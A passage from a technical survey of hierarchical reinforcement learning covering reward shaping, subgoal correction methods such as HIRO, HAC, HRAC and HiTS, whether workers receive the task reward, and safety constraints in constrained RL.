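Most workers have a limited number of steps for each subgoal. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that with a finite limit, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return and depends on where the agent stops. Suppose the subgoal is to push the cube to a mark without picking it up, and success is worth 3 after discounting. With the potential used above, a worker that is holding the cube after ten steps gains 0.9¹⁰ × 10, or about 3.49, so the reward favors holding the cube over completing the subgoal.

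Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode removes this incentive but also some of the guidance, because every run that misses the goal then has the same return, whether the agent nearly reached it or never moved. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points this out and keeps non-zero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning.

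If the potential is the negative distance to the current subgoal, it changes whenever the manager picks a new subgoal. Bahrpeyma describes a version of the theorem for potentials that change over time. For the shaping terms to cancel, each step has to use the old potential for the state the worker leaves and the new potential for the state it enters. Suppose the worker is one unit from its subgoal and the manager picks another one eight units away. With γ = 0.9, the worker's shaping reward for that step is 0.9 × (−8) + 1 = −6.2, a loss caused by the manager's switch rather than the worker's action. Later terms cancel this loss, but the sudden jump could still make learning noisier.

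Extending the theorem further takes care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes how researchers found that one method for converting bonuses into potentials could change the best policy after all, and replaced it with one that gradually reduces the bonus to zero by the end of training. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that a potential can safely depend on the states the agent has already visited, so a designer can base it on how many subgoals the agent has completed so far.

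A potential based on straight-line distance still leads the agent up to the wall. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that it gave no clear benefit over no shaping. Using the length of the shortest open path instead sped up learning, but computing that path required a map of the grid, which a designer may not have.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a potential produces the same Q-learning updates as using the potentials as initial Q-values. The agent therefore gets a head start if the potentials are good estimates, but has to unlearn them if they are bad. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks.

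**Harmful mistakes during training.** Shaping more than doubled early deaths in some of the lava experiments. With the wider of two fields of view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, compared with 53.3% with the straight-line potential and 28.9% with the shortest-path potential. The potentials had to be zero in final states and were negative everywhere else. Falling into lava ends the episode, so it raised the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards add up to the same amount either way, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has only begun to learn this.

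**Shaped agents can still get stuck.** With the narrower view, three of ten agents using the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned the easier wall task, which all ten agents without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of negative potentials, which give the agent a small positive reward for standing still. They added a constant to the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, but two of ten agents still failed. The researchers don't know why. The theorem only covers which policy is best, so a learning algorithm may still never find it.

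### Rewards written by language models

Since designers find it hard to foresee loopholes, some researchers now have language models write the rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that these rewards usually lack the potential-based guarantee. Its discussion of loopholes is theoretical. A bonus the agent can collect at every step may encourage it to delay finishing. With γ = 0.9, for instance, earning 1 per step forever is worth 10, so a worker earns more by hovering near its subgoal than by finishing for a reward of 8.

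A bonus that the agent can collect only once avoids this but can still change which route is best. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent can either finish in five steps for a reward of 10 or take eight steps and collect a bonus of 3 on the fourth. The direct route is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. The longer route is worth about 4.78 for finishing plus 2.19 for the bonus, or 6.97, so the agent takes it even though the bonus was only supposed to help it learn.

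In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) consider the usual distance and direction rewards too coarse for tasks with several stages. In their system, a language model writes several possible reward functions for a list of subgoals, such as picking up a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. The system tests them in the environment, and the language model picks one. A second network learns to predict the return from the run so far, using features based on the chosen reward function. The agent's reward at each step is the change in that prediction.

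These changes in the network's prediction add up to the last prediction minus the first, much as in potential-based shaping. An agent therefore can't increase its total reward by repeating an action unless the repetition raises the prediction. It could still earn reward for behaviour that the network overrates.

In a task with one key and one door, the method learned faster than an agent that received only the task reward. With enough training, that agent caught up and in some cases scored about 5% higher. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison report no exploits, but they ran only four training runs on this task and three on a harder one with two doors. In the harder task they also disabled the action for dropping a key, so the agent could not pick up and drop the same key for reward.

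The simple rules used to label the current subgoal for training contained an error. If the agent dropped the key after opening the door, the rules labelled its subgoal as picking up the key again. The image model trained on these labels still correctly identified the subgoal as reaching the goal. A reward based directly on the rules could have sent the agent back for a key it no longer needed.

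## Getting the manager to set reachable and useful subgoals

Even with a well-designed reward, a worker is of little use if its manager sets subgoals that are out of reach, or that are easy to reach but don't help complete the task. The manager has trouble identifying these subgoals because the worker changes while the manager is learning about it.

### Why old experience misleads the manager

Suppose an agent moves along a line. Early in training, the manager sets a goal of +4 from position 0, but the worker only reaches position 1. The system stores the starting position, the goal, the task reward and the final position. Much later, the worker has improved and would move the full +4. If the manager learns from the old record, it still estimates the value of the goal +4 from a move that ended at position 1. If the task reward is at position 4, the manager will undervalue that goal, even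 though the worker would now reach the reward.

This is the non-stationarity mentioned in earlier sections. Unlike with drifting goal codes, +4 means the same thing throughout, and only the worker's response has changed. FuN avoids stale records by discarding its experience after each update, and Dayan and Hinton's managers learned only from orders that the levels below had obeyed. Both approaches throw away useful information, because the old record still gives the correct task reward for going from 0 to 1, even though it no longer shows how the worker responds to +4.

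### HIRO: find a goal that explains the old actions

HIRO keeps the record but replaces its goal with one that would make today's worker act roughly as the old worker did. For each candidate goal g̃, it goes through the recorded states s_i and compares the recorded actions a_i with those today's worker would choose:

score(g̃) = −½ Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i)‖²

Here μ is the worker's current policy, and g̃_i is what remains of the candidate goal after the movement already made. A higher score means the current worker would have been more likely to take the recorded actions.

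Nachum and colleagues try ten candidate goals for each record: the original goal, the movement that took place, and eight random goals centred on that movement. Suppose the old worker reached position 1 in two moves of 0.5, and the current worker heads straight for its target at up to 2 units per step. The table compares four candidates.

| Candidate goal | Moves today's worker would choose | Sum of squared differences from the old moves |
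|---|---|---|
| +4 (original) | 2, then 2 | 4.5 |
| +2 (random) | 2, then 1.5 | 3.25 |
| +1 (actual movement) | 1, then 0.5 | 0.25 |
| +0.75 (random) | 0.75, then 0.25 | 0.125 |

Of these four, HIRO would keep +0.75, but this correction is only approximate. If the manager set a goal of +0.75, the current worker would stop at 0.75, yet the corrected record still gives position 1 as the outcome, because HIRO checks the worker's choices only at the states the old worker visited.

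*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by using a learned model of the environment to simulate where the current worker would go. The full system outperformed earlier methods on tasks with sparse rewards, but it also changed the worker's training in two other ways and used a landmark-based planner.

Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original goal and weighting each record by how much more likely the current worker is to take the recorded actions than the earlier worker was. These weights are correct on average but vary widely. For a record of ten actions, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if each action is twice as likely as before, and about 0.001 if each is half as likely. A few records then dominate training, and the method did not work well in practice.

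Training without any correction often did quite well. The correction made a clear difference only on Ant Push and Ant Fall, the harder tasks with movable blocks.

Nachum and colleagues also tested a simpler way to avoid the problem: they trained the worker alone for two million steps on random goals, then froze it. This did better than HIRO on Ant Gather, the apple-collecting task. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, probably because the worker needs different skills at different stages and can't learn them once frozen. The Ant Gather result suggests that the correction removes only part of the problem. Another drawback of the correction is that the best replacement goal can change every time the worker does.

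### Hierarchical Actor-Critic: assume success, then test

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler replacement in its system, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC). When the worker misses a subgoal, HAC rewrites the record as if the manager had set the state the worker reached as the subgoal. In the example, "subgoal +4, reached 1" becomes "subgoal +1, reached 1". A perfect worker given the new subgoal would have produced the same result, so the record stays valid however much the real worker improves. The manager can therefore start learning while the worker is still poor.

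HAC also copies its records and, in the copies, replaces the goal the agent was pursuing with a state it reached later. Every sequence of actions then contains at least one success, which helps when rewards are rare.

Wang and colleagues object that HAC's rewritten goals match the past worker's behavior rather than the current worker's. This matters most while the worker is unreliable. A manager trained on the rewritten record learns as if the goal +1 leads to position 1, but the current worker may still miss it.

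The rewritten records contain only subgoals that the worker reached within its limit of H steps, so the manager's value estimates for more distant subgoals are guesses, and some are too high. When Levy and colleagues trained HAC without a safeguard, the managers always learned to set subgoals that had high estimated values but that the level below could not reach in time.

"Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight" discourages unreachable subgoals by testing some of them. For 30% of subgoals, the levels below act without the random noise they normally add for exploration. If they still miss the subgoal, the manager receives a penalty of −H, where H is the maximum number of actions a level can take to reach a subgoal. Every other subgoal earns −1, or 0 if it completes the task.

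Suppose H = 10, the rewritten records give a subgoal a value of −3, and one in five of its records is a failed test. Its average value is then (4 × −3 − 10)/5 = −4.4. This somewhat discourages the manager from choosing the subgoal for now, but the value recovers as the worker improves. If no worker could reach a subgoal in ten steps, all its records are failed tests, so its value falls to −10.

Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018) acknowledge in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* that subgoal testing can give the manager contradictory information, because the same subgoal may look good in one record and be penalized in another. They expect the contradictions to average out and to diminish as the worker's policy stabilizes.

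**The temptation to ask for too little.** A manager that pays for missed subgoals can avoid the penalty by asking for easy ones. HAC discourages this by charging for each subgoal. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away. Two subgoals of ten steps cost 1 in total, because the last one earns 0, while ten subgoals of two steps cost 9. Suppose the worker never misses the short subgoals, while each miss of a long one costs 10 and the worker then tries again from the same place. The long ones are still better unless the worker fails in more than about 29% of its attempts at them. (This ignores discounting and the rewritten records.)

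Exploration noise makes workers miss more subgoals, especially distant ones. This is probably why HAC did significantly worse when Levy and colleagues penalised every miss, including those made with noise. They suggest that the managers became too conservative and then had to learn longer sequences of subgoals.

HAC outperformed flat agents on every task in the 2017 paper, and three levels outperformed two. Two-level HAC also beat HIRO at balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and reaching a target with an ant. These tasks rarely gave rewards, which favours HAC's use of hindsight, and they did not include Ant Push or Ant Fall. The designers also chose by hand how close the agent had to get to a subgoal for it to count as reached. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) found both hindsight techniques and subgoal testing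 effective in a different system.

### HRAC: only allow nearby subgoals

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the manager's choices instead of correcting them afterwards. If the manager makes a decision every k steps, the allowed subgoals from state s are

G(s, k) = { g : d(s, g) ≤ k }

where d(s, g) is the number of steps the best possible policy needs on average to get from s to g. Unlike straight-line distance, this measure takes walls into account.

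Suppose k = 10 and the manager's target is a door 30 steps away. The manager can instead set as the subgoal the state ten steps along the shortest route. A perfect worker takes the same ten actions for either subgoal, because the first part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to prove that limiting subgoals to states within k steps doesn't rule out the best behaviour in a deterministic environment where the agent can get from any state to any other. The limit also leaves the manager far fewer subgoals to explore, and the worker earns its reward more often because it reaches its subgoals more often.

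The argument is weaker when the environment is random. For example, a slippery floor might carry the agent into either lane of a corridor, both of which lead to the door. A worker heading for a spot in the left lane may waste steps getting back there after slipping into the right, while one heading for the door can carry on in either lane. *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up, proves that the resulting loss of value is bounded by an amount that depends on how the environment moves between states.

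**Learning what is nearby.** The system, called HRAC, keeps a table of which pairs of visited places the agent has travelled between within k steps. It combines experience from all stages of training, because any single version of the worker may take a poor route. A network learns from this table to judge distances between places. In its ideal form, the manager's penalty is

η · max(d(s, g)/k − 1, 0)

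With k = 10, a subgoal 15 steps away incurs a penalty of 0.5η, and one 8 steps away incurs none. The penalty is part of the manager's training loss, so its gradient pulls distant subgoals closer. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the manager a negative reward for distant subgoals instead, but this performed worse.

HRAC outperformed HIRO on four of five tasks, including two ant mazes, and matched it in a grid maze with frequent rewards. It also outperformed HIRO with random noise added to the ant's position.

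HRAC's main drawback is the size of its table, which covers every pair of cells in the goal space. In the experiments, goals were only horizontal positions, which HRAC divided into one-unit squares for the ant tasks. A 24-by-24 area has 576 squares and about 332,000 pairs. Adding a third coordinate with 24 values gives 13,824 cells and about 191 million pairs. HRAC therefore needs someone to choose a small goal space. Its allowed set is also based on what the best known behaviour can reach, so the current worker may still fail to reach a subgoal in that set.

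### HiTS: say when to arrive

In an environment that changes on its own, a manager's subgoals can stop working when the worker gets faster. Suppose the manager learns to send the worker to a ledge that takes 12 steps to reach, so that the worker gets there just as a moving platform arrives. If the worker then learns to reach the ledge in seven steps, the platform won't be there yet. HAC's rewriting doesn't help, because the record correctly shows the worker reaching the requested ledge in both cases, and only the platform's position differs.

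*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* introduces HiTS, in which the manager specifies both a subgoal and the number of steps until the worker should be there. The worker receives a reward of 1 if it is at the subgoal when the time runs out, and 0 otherwise. The manager then chooses another subgoal, whether or not the worker succeeded. It receives a small penalty for each subgoal, which discourages it from choosing too often.

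Like HAC, HiTS still replaces the manager's subgoal with the place the worker reached. It doesn't need to replace the time, since the manager fixed it. If the platform moves independently of the agent, its position depends only on how much time has passed, so a faster worker no longer changes the result.

In a game with moving platforms, HiTS succeeded about 86% of the time, compared with about 40% for HAC. Some HAC runs found a solution, but it usually broke down as the worker became faster. In a simulated tennis task, HAC's performance fell after about 1.5 million steps, while HiTS reached about 40% success within 20 million. Giving HAC a clock and adding arrival times to its subgoals made it worse on the platform task. HAC kept pursuing a subgoal after its deadline had passed, until it used up its allotted steps.

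The manager must now choose an extra quantity, and the designer must separate what the agent controls directly from the rest of the environment. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't affect the rest at all. In practice, brief contact such as hitting a ball is acceptable if the manager learns to time a subgoal to match it. HiTS also keeps subgoal testing, so the penalties still depend on the current worker. Its results on the platform and tennis tasks varied widely between runs.

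### Reachable subgoals that do not help

In *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2024) report that in systems with rare rewards and subgoal testing, the manager commonly learns to avoid penalties instead of earning the task reward, and sets easy subgoals that make no progress. They report that only a narrow range of penalties avoids this.

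One remedy is to adjust how close the worker has to get for a subgoal to count as reached. A fixed threshold can be impossible for a new worker to meet and too loose for a trained one. For each coordinate, the method stores the distances by which the worker missed its last 1,000 subgoals and sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of those distances. With a quantile of 0.5, half of the recent attempts would have been close enough in any one coordinate, but if a subgoal has three unrelated coordinates, only about one attempt in eight would have been close enough in all three.

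The method was added to HAC and HiTS and tested in four environments. Starting from the original thresholds, it improved performance in every case except HiTS on the platform task. No single quantile was best in every case, so the designer still has to tune it. The method adjusts the standard for success to the worker's ability, but it doesn't check whether reaching the subgoal helps with the task.

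*S3* (2026) argues that reachable subgoals should also have predictable results. For example, a worker might be able to squeeze through a narrow doorway but do so unreliably, while it almost always reaches a nearby junction. *S3* trains a network to predict the range of places where the worker might end up after each subgoal. It adds a term to the manager's reward that favours subgoals with a narrow range. The system builds on HRAC, so the comparison between them shows what this term adds. These are average success rates over five runs of five million steps, with standard errors:

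| Task | *S3* | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37% ± 5 | 6% ± 6 | 0% ± 0 |
| Ant Push | 19% ± 11 | 13% ± 10 | 18% ± 18 |
| Ant Maze | 83% ± 2 | 79% ± 7 | 83% ± 4 |

The gain is large on Ant Fall, where avoiding unpredictable results matters a lot because a badly placed block makes the task impossible. HRAC's score of zero on the same task shows that nearby subgoals aren't necessarily useful. On Ant Push, the differences are too small to mean much. HRAC's average there equals its standard error, which can happen only if all the successes came from one run. HIRO again fell far short of its original results on Ant Push and Ant Fall, although these runs had half as many steps.

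Favouring predictability carries the same risk as penalising misses, since a worker that stands still is very predictable. This did not happen in *S3*'s Ant Push example, where the ant's final positions moved closer to the subgoals during training. But if the only route to the target is through the narrow doorway, too strong a preference for the junction would keep the agent from reaching the target. *S3* presents the extra term as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. However, the guarantee from Ng and colleagues covers potentials that depend only on the state, and this one also depends on the subgoal the manager chooses.

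### What Director's manager learned to ask for

Director trains its manager on imagined runs with the current worker, so a subgoal is valuable if trying to reach it brings task reward or leads somewhere unfamiliar, even if the worker never gets there. Director doesn't penalize missed subgoals or limit how far away they can be. In one 3D arena, the manager's goals showed useful objects against walls that didn't match the real ones, and the worker still reached the objects, though a strict subgoal test might have counted these attempts as failures.

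Hafner and colleagues turned the manager's goals into images and found that the goals changed as the worker improved. In an ant maze, the manager set fewer intermediate goals along the route once the worker could reach more distant places. In Crafter, a survival game, the goals showed more wood and stone in the inventory and, as night fell, a cave or small island where the agent could hide. For a walking robot, the manager set a forward-leaning pose as the goal and left the leg movements to the worker.

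In Pong, the manager's goals specified only a higher number on the score display. Hafner and colleagues call this a "hands-off approach" and report that the manager often uses it when a task is easy for the worker to learn.

This is arguably good delegation. Zhang and colleagues' argument about nearby subgoals also supports distant ones when the worker already knows the way, because a distant subgoal then produces the same actions as a series of nearby ones. Extra subgoals would only give the manager more chances to make a mistake. The worker in Director's standard version doesn't receive the task reward, so the picture of a higher score also gives it information it needs.

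A distant subgoal leaves the worker to find the route, which is the difficulty a hierarchy should reduce. In Pong, the manager's subgoal may be sensible, but it nearly restates the task reward. It doesn't break the task into parts, so the worker faces nearly the same problem as a flat agent.

In the ant maze, by contrast, the manager set intermediate goals while the worker was still learning and dropped them later. The flat agents never learned the larger mazes, so those early goals may have been necessary even if the trained worker could do without them. The images alone can't show whether they were, because Director's manager also had an exploration bonus and needed it to solve the maze.

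## Deciding whether the worker also receives the task reward

FuN's worker learns from both the task reward and the subgoal reward, while the worker in Director's standard version learns from the subgoal reward alone. Designs already differed on this when feudal reinforcement learning was introduced. Dayan and Hinton gave the task reward only to the top level. They also described a 1992 study by Jameson, who built two versions of a pole-balancing system. In one, the lower level learned to follow the upper level's commands, with a reward based on its squared error. In the other, both levels received the same reward from the environment, and the lower level also had to make its predictions of future reward depend on the upper level's output. Both versions learned to balance the pole for long periods.

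### The case for hiding it

Suppose an inexperienced manager sends the worker through the left door when the task reward is behind the right one. A worker that learns only from the subgoal reward gets better at reaching the left door, and the manager learns that going left earns nothing. If the worker also received the task reward, it could learn to go right whatever the order. The manager would then get the same result from both orders and couldn't learn which was better. If the reward later moved behind the left door, the worker would have to unlearn going right before it could follow the order "left" again.

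Hiding the task reward from the worker should also make its skills easier to reuse, because a worker trained only to reach subgoals has not learned to favour the old task. When Manenti and Iannelli moved the goal in their grid, the system whose worker was trained on the subgoal reward alone needed about a fifth fewer episodes.

Hiding the task reward from the worker also makes success easier to interpret, which is why Hafner and colleagues objected to FuN sharing it. Director's worker doesn't receive the task reward, so when Director succeeds, its subgoals must be directing the worker towards useful behaviour, though they may still do little to divide up the task, as in Pong.

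### The case for sharing it

A subgoal specifies where the worker should end up but usually omits much of what matters on the way. Suppose the ant in the apple-collecting task has to cross the room and can take either of two ten-step routes, one past an apple and the other past a bomb. Both routes earn the same subgoal reward, so only the task reward gives the worker a reason to prefer the one with the apple. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that a manager may be "too coarse-grained" to provide such details.

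The task reward can also make up for a bad subgoal. If the manager asks for a position on the far side of a pit, a reward for getting closer may draw the worker over the edge. If the task reward includes a penalty for falling, the worker learns to go around the pit, or to ignore the subgoal if there is no way around. Early in training, when the manager chooses subgoals almost at random, the task reward may be the only useful guidance the worker gets. Xing included the task reward in the worker's reward to improve performance.

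A worker that doesn't receive the task reward depends much more on the rest of the interface. The manager has to be able to express everything the worker needs, and the subgoal reward has to make the worker act on it.

### What a mixed reward trades away

FuN's designers chose what they called a "softer approach" than complete reward hiding. The worker maximises

R + αR_I

where R is the task return, R_I is the subgoal return and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose obeying the manager earns a subgoal return of 0.8 and no task return, while a shortcut earns a task return of 0.5 and no subgoal return. The worker obeys only if 0.8α > 0.5, which means α must be above 0.625.

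| Choice | Task return | Subgoal return | Total, α = 0.5 | Total, α = 0.625 | Total, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Take the shortcut | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Whether the worker should obey depends on what happens later. Suppose obeying also leads to a task reward of 1 after 60 steps, and taking the shortcut forfeits it. In some of FuN's Atari runs, the discount factor was 0.99 for the manager and 0.95 for the worker. The later reward is then worth about 0.55 to the manager, which makes the manager's order better than the shortcut. It is worth only about 0.05 to the worker, so the worker obeys if α is above about 0.57.

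The worker's threshold is therefore 0.57 for this good order and 0.625 for a bad one with no later reward. With α = 0.5 it ignores both orders, and with α = 0.7 it obeys both. It obeys the good order and rejects the bad one only when α is in the narrow range between the thresholds. A single weight mostly determines how obedient the worker is and does little to help it tell good orders from bad ones.

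The threshold also depends on the size of the task reward. If the shortcut earned 1 instead of 0.5, α would have to exceed 1.25, which is outside FuN's range. FuN clips each Atari reward to between −1 and 1, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it, because a shortcut can earn several rewards.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports how scores varied with α when the other main training settings stayed fixed. In Gravitar and Amidar, two games that need long-term planning, higher α clearly went with higher scores. In other games, the best α could be below 1.

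### Three tests of the worker's access

FuN's formula always gives the task return a weight of 1, so changing α can't remove it. Vezhnevets and colleagues therefore trained a separate, purely feudal version whose worker received only the subgoal reward. It did worse than the full system, so giving the worker the task reward helped. But it did better than the other variants in the same set of tests, including the one described earlier that had no subgoal reward. This suggests that removing the task reward hurts performance less than removing meaningful subgoals, although the variant without a subgoal reward also trained its manager differently.

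Hafner and colleagues compared Director's standard worker with one that learned from both the subgoal return, weighted at 1.0, and the task return, weighted at 0.5. They tested both on Atari games, simulated robots and other standard benchmarks, most of which need little long-term planning. The task reward mattered less than they had expected, but adding it closed the remaining gap to the flat agent Dreamer. Across 55 Atari games, the version with both rewards exceeded Dreamer's median score relative to human performance.

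This fits the argument that the worker can use the task reward to fill in details. It is weaker evidence that the manager helps, because a worker with the task reward could match a flat agent by behaving like one. Better evidence for the manager is that the standard version of Director succeeded in the large ant mazes and the longer pin pad tasks, where the flat agents failed.

In the student project on picking up a cube with a robot arm, two runs that differed only in the weight on the worker's task reward produced the sharpest contrast. With the weight fixed at 0.5, the robot reached a 100% success rate. When the weight fell gradually from 0.5 to 0, success stayed near zero throughout training. The students concluded that the manager contributed little, because a worker with useful subgoals should have been able to learn from them alone.

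That conclusion assumes the subgoal reward would have taught the worker to carry out a good subgoal. Several of the project's rewards failed to encourage the intended behaviour. In the earlier worked example, the manager set exactly the right subgoal, but carrying the cube there earned 90 points less subgoal reward than moving an empty gripper. If the task reward had a weight of 0.5, a task reward above 180 would make grasping worthwhile. With a weight of 0, the worker would have no reason to grasp, so it would fail however well the manager chose subgoals.

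The manager may also have had too few examples of subgoals that led to success, because the robot almost never succeeded, even while the worker still received some task reward. The students have some further evidence for their view. When they froze a trained manager and trained a new worker under it on a modified arm, the result was worse than with any other transfer method they tried. But this test also depended on the new worker learning properly.

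The two runs show that this worker needed the task reward, but they do not show why. Supplying ideal subgoals by hand would help separate these explanations. If the worker still failed without the task reward, the cause would be its own training or the form of the subgoals, not the manager's choices.

### Rewarding the worker with the manager's advantage

A designer can also give the worker a reward calculated from the task reward instead of the task reward itself. Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, did this in a system called HAAR. Its manager chooses one of six skills, which then runs for k steps. The worker's total reward for those steps is the manager's estimated advantage:

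A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the task reward collected while the skill runs, V is the manager's value estimate, s is the state where the skill starts and s′ is the state where it ends. Each of the skill's k steps receives A/k, where A is the advantage. Suppose the skill runs for ten steps and collects no task reward, but takes the agent from a state with value 2 to one with value 3. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is 0.97 and the worker receives 0.097 per step. If the skill instead ends in a state with value 1, the advantage is −1.01 and the worker receives about −0.1 per step.

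As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate values cancel over a whole run, so the discounted advantages add up to the task return minus V(s₀), the value of the starting state. The worker can't change V(s₀), so increasing its total also increases the task return. Li and colleagues use this to prove that improving the worker improves the whole system. The proof assumes that the manager stays fixed during the worker's update, both discount factors are close to 1, and k is not too large. In practice, they updated both levels from the same experience, which was about twice as fast as alternating between them and led to the same final success rate.

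HAAR is therefore closer to sharing the task reward than to hiding it. Its worker receives no reward just for performing the skill the manager picks. If the manager picks the wrong skill and the agent reaches a dead end, the worker receives a negative reward even if it performed the skill perfectly. The manager's mistakes can then spoil the worker's training, which Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding was meant to prevent.

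The advantage also depends on the manager having useful value estimates. If the agent has never found a reward and estimates every state's value as zero, every advantage is zero too. HAAR avoids this by first training a varied set of skills, so that the agent explores well enough to find some rewards.

In the ant and swimmer mazes and the apple-collecting task, HAAR learned faster and performed better than a system that kept the same initial skills frozen. A flat agent almost never succeeded in the mazes. HAAR's skills also sped up learning when transferred to a mirrored maze and a spiral one, which weakens the claim that reusable skills require hiding the task reward from the worker. What the worker observes may matter as much for reuse as its reward, because HAAR's worker observed only the robot's own joints and so couldn't memorise where the walls or the goal were.

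*ArCHer* (2024) uses a related design for language models. Its upper level estimates the value of whole messages, and its lower level learns to write messages with high estimated value.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In their grid experiments, Manenti and Iannelli tested reward sharing directly by giving the worker the subgoal reward plus ζ times the task reward. The system learned faster with ζ above zero than with ζ = 0. But with ζ = 0 it still reached the same total reward as flat Q-learning, so the worker didn't need the task reward for good final performance in this small grid. Their convergence proof allows any bounded reward for the worker, so it gives no reason to prefer either choice.

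Sharing did serious harm in one test by Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Ten workers under one manager moved around a grid containing resources. A worker could earn an immediate reward by consuming a resource, or deliver it to a fixed place, which made the episode longer and could bring more reward later. The researchers compared a reward based on the manager's advantage, the same reward with the task reward added, and the task reward alone. These are average returns over eight runs:

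| Worker's reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 |
| Advantage plus task reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 |
| Task reward alone | 565 | 446 | 375 |

On the easy level, adding the task reward may have helped, though the difference was similar in size to the variation between runs. On the hard level, it removed most of the benefit of the manager's signal, probably because the immediate reward led workers to consume resources they should have delivered, much like the shortcut in the calculation above. In a second environment, where robots explored an area together, adding the task reward made little difference.

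Researchers training language models face the same decision when one model delegates to another. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that can hand subtasks to copies of itself. The test was a crafting game in which making one item may first require making several others. The success rate was 89% when each copy received a reward for its own subtask and 79% when every copy received the reward for the original task. Without a correction that kept the more numerous lower-level copies from dominating training, the rates were 75% and 61%.

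The comparison by Gandhi and colleagues supports rewarding workers for their own assignments, though under favourable conditions. The game can check exactly whether a copy has made the requested item, so the subgoal reward is accurate. The same model also plays both manager and worker, so part of the gain may come from learning to craft better rather than from better delegation. The comparison didn't include a mixture of the subgoal and task rewards.

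*CoDA* (2025) describes a different problem with using the task reward alone. When its language-model planner and executor were trained only on whether the final answer was correct, the system often answered without searching. The executor went unused, and accuracy stayed low. As with option-critic, rewarding only the overall result did not specifically encourage the system to keep using its hierarchy.

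Many delegated tasks have no exact test of success, so designers combine several imperfect signals. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), a subagent's reward is a weighted sum of scores for the format of its output, the correctness of the main agent's final answer, and the quality of its work as rated by another language model. The final-answer score encourages the subagent to improve the overall result, but it also rewards a useless report whenever the main agent gets the answer right without it.

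*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) tries to avoid such undeserved credit. A judge rates what each subagent's report contributes without access to the main agent's final response or the verdict on whether it was correct, so a correct answer can't inflate the rating of a poor report. If the judge rates a subagent's contribution as neutral, the subagent still learns from the team's result.

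## Placing safety constraints on the manager or on the worker

A penalty in the task reward can teach an agent to avoid a pit, but the designer then has to decide how much task reward one fall is worth. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. The environment gives a reward and a separate cost at each step, such as a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard. The agent should maximise its return while keeping its expected cost within a budget d:

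maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. The most common training method uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that training adjusts automatically. The agent maximises J(π) − λJ_c(π), and after each round λ changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(J_c(π) − d))

where ρ is a step size. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has two routes. The short one has a return of 10 and a cost of 40, and the long one has a return of 8 and a cost of 10. With λ = 0 the agent takes the short route. If ρ = 0.01, λ rises to 0.15, which makes the short route worth 4 and the long one 6.5. The agent switches to the long route, λ falls back to 0, and the cycle repeats.

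The average cost is exactly 25, so the agent meets its budget even though half of its episodes cost 40. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) instead limits the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = 0.5, that average is 40, so the agent exceeds its budget. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) requires safety at every moment, because even one collision between vehicles is unacceptable.

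### What each level can prevent

In a hierarchy, the designer can limit the manager's subgoals, the worker's actions or both.

| Level | What it can observe | How often it can react | Violations it is responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The wider route and the cost of the whole episode | Once per subgoal | Subgoals that are unsafe or have no safe route to them |
| Worker | Its immediate surroundings and its own speed | Every step | Violations on the way to a subgoal that it could have reached safely |

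When both levels have safety constraints, the worker can catch some of the manager's mistakes. Deciding which level caused a violation still requires finding out whether a safe route existed.

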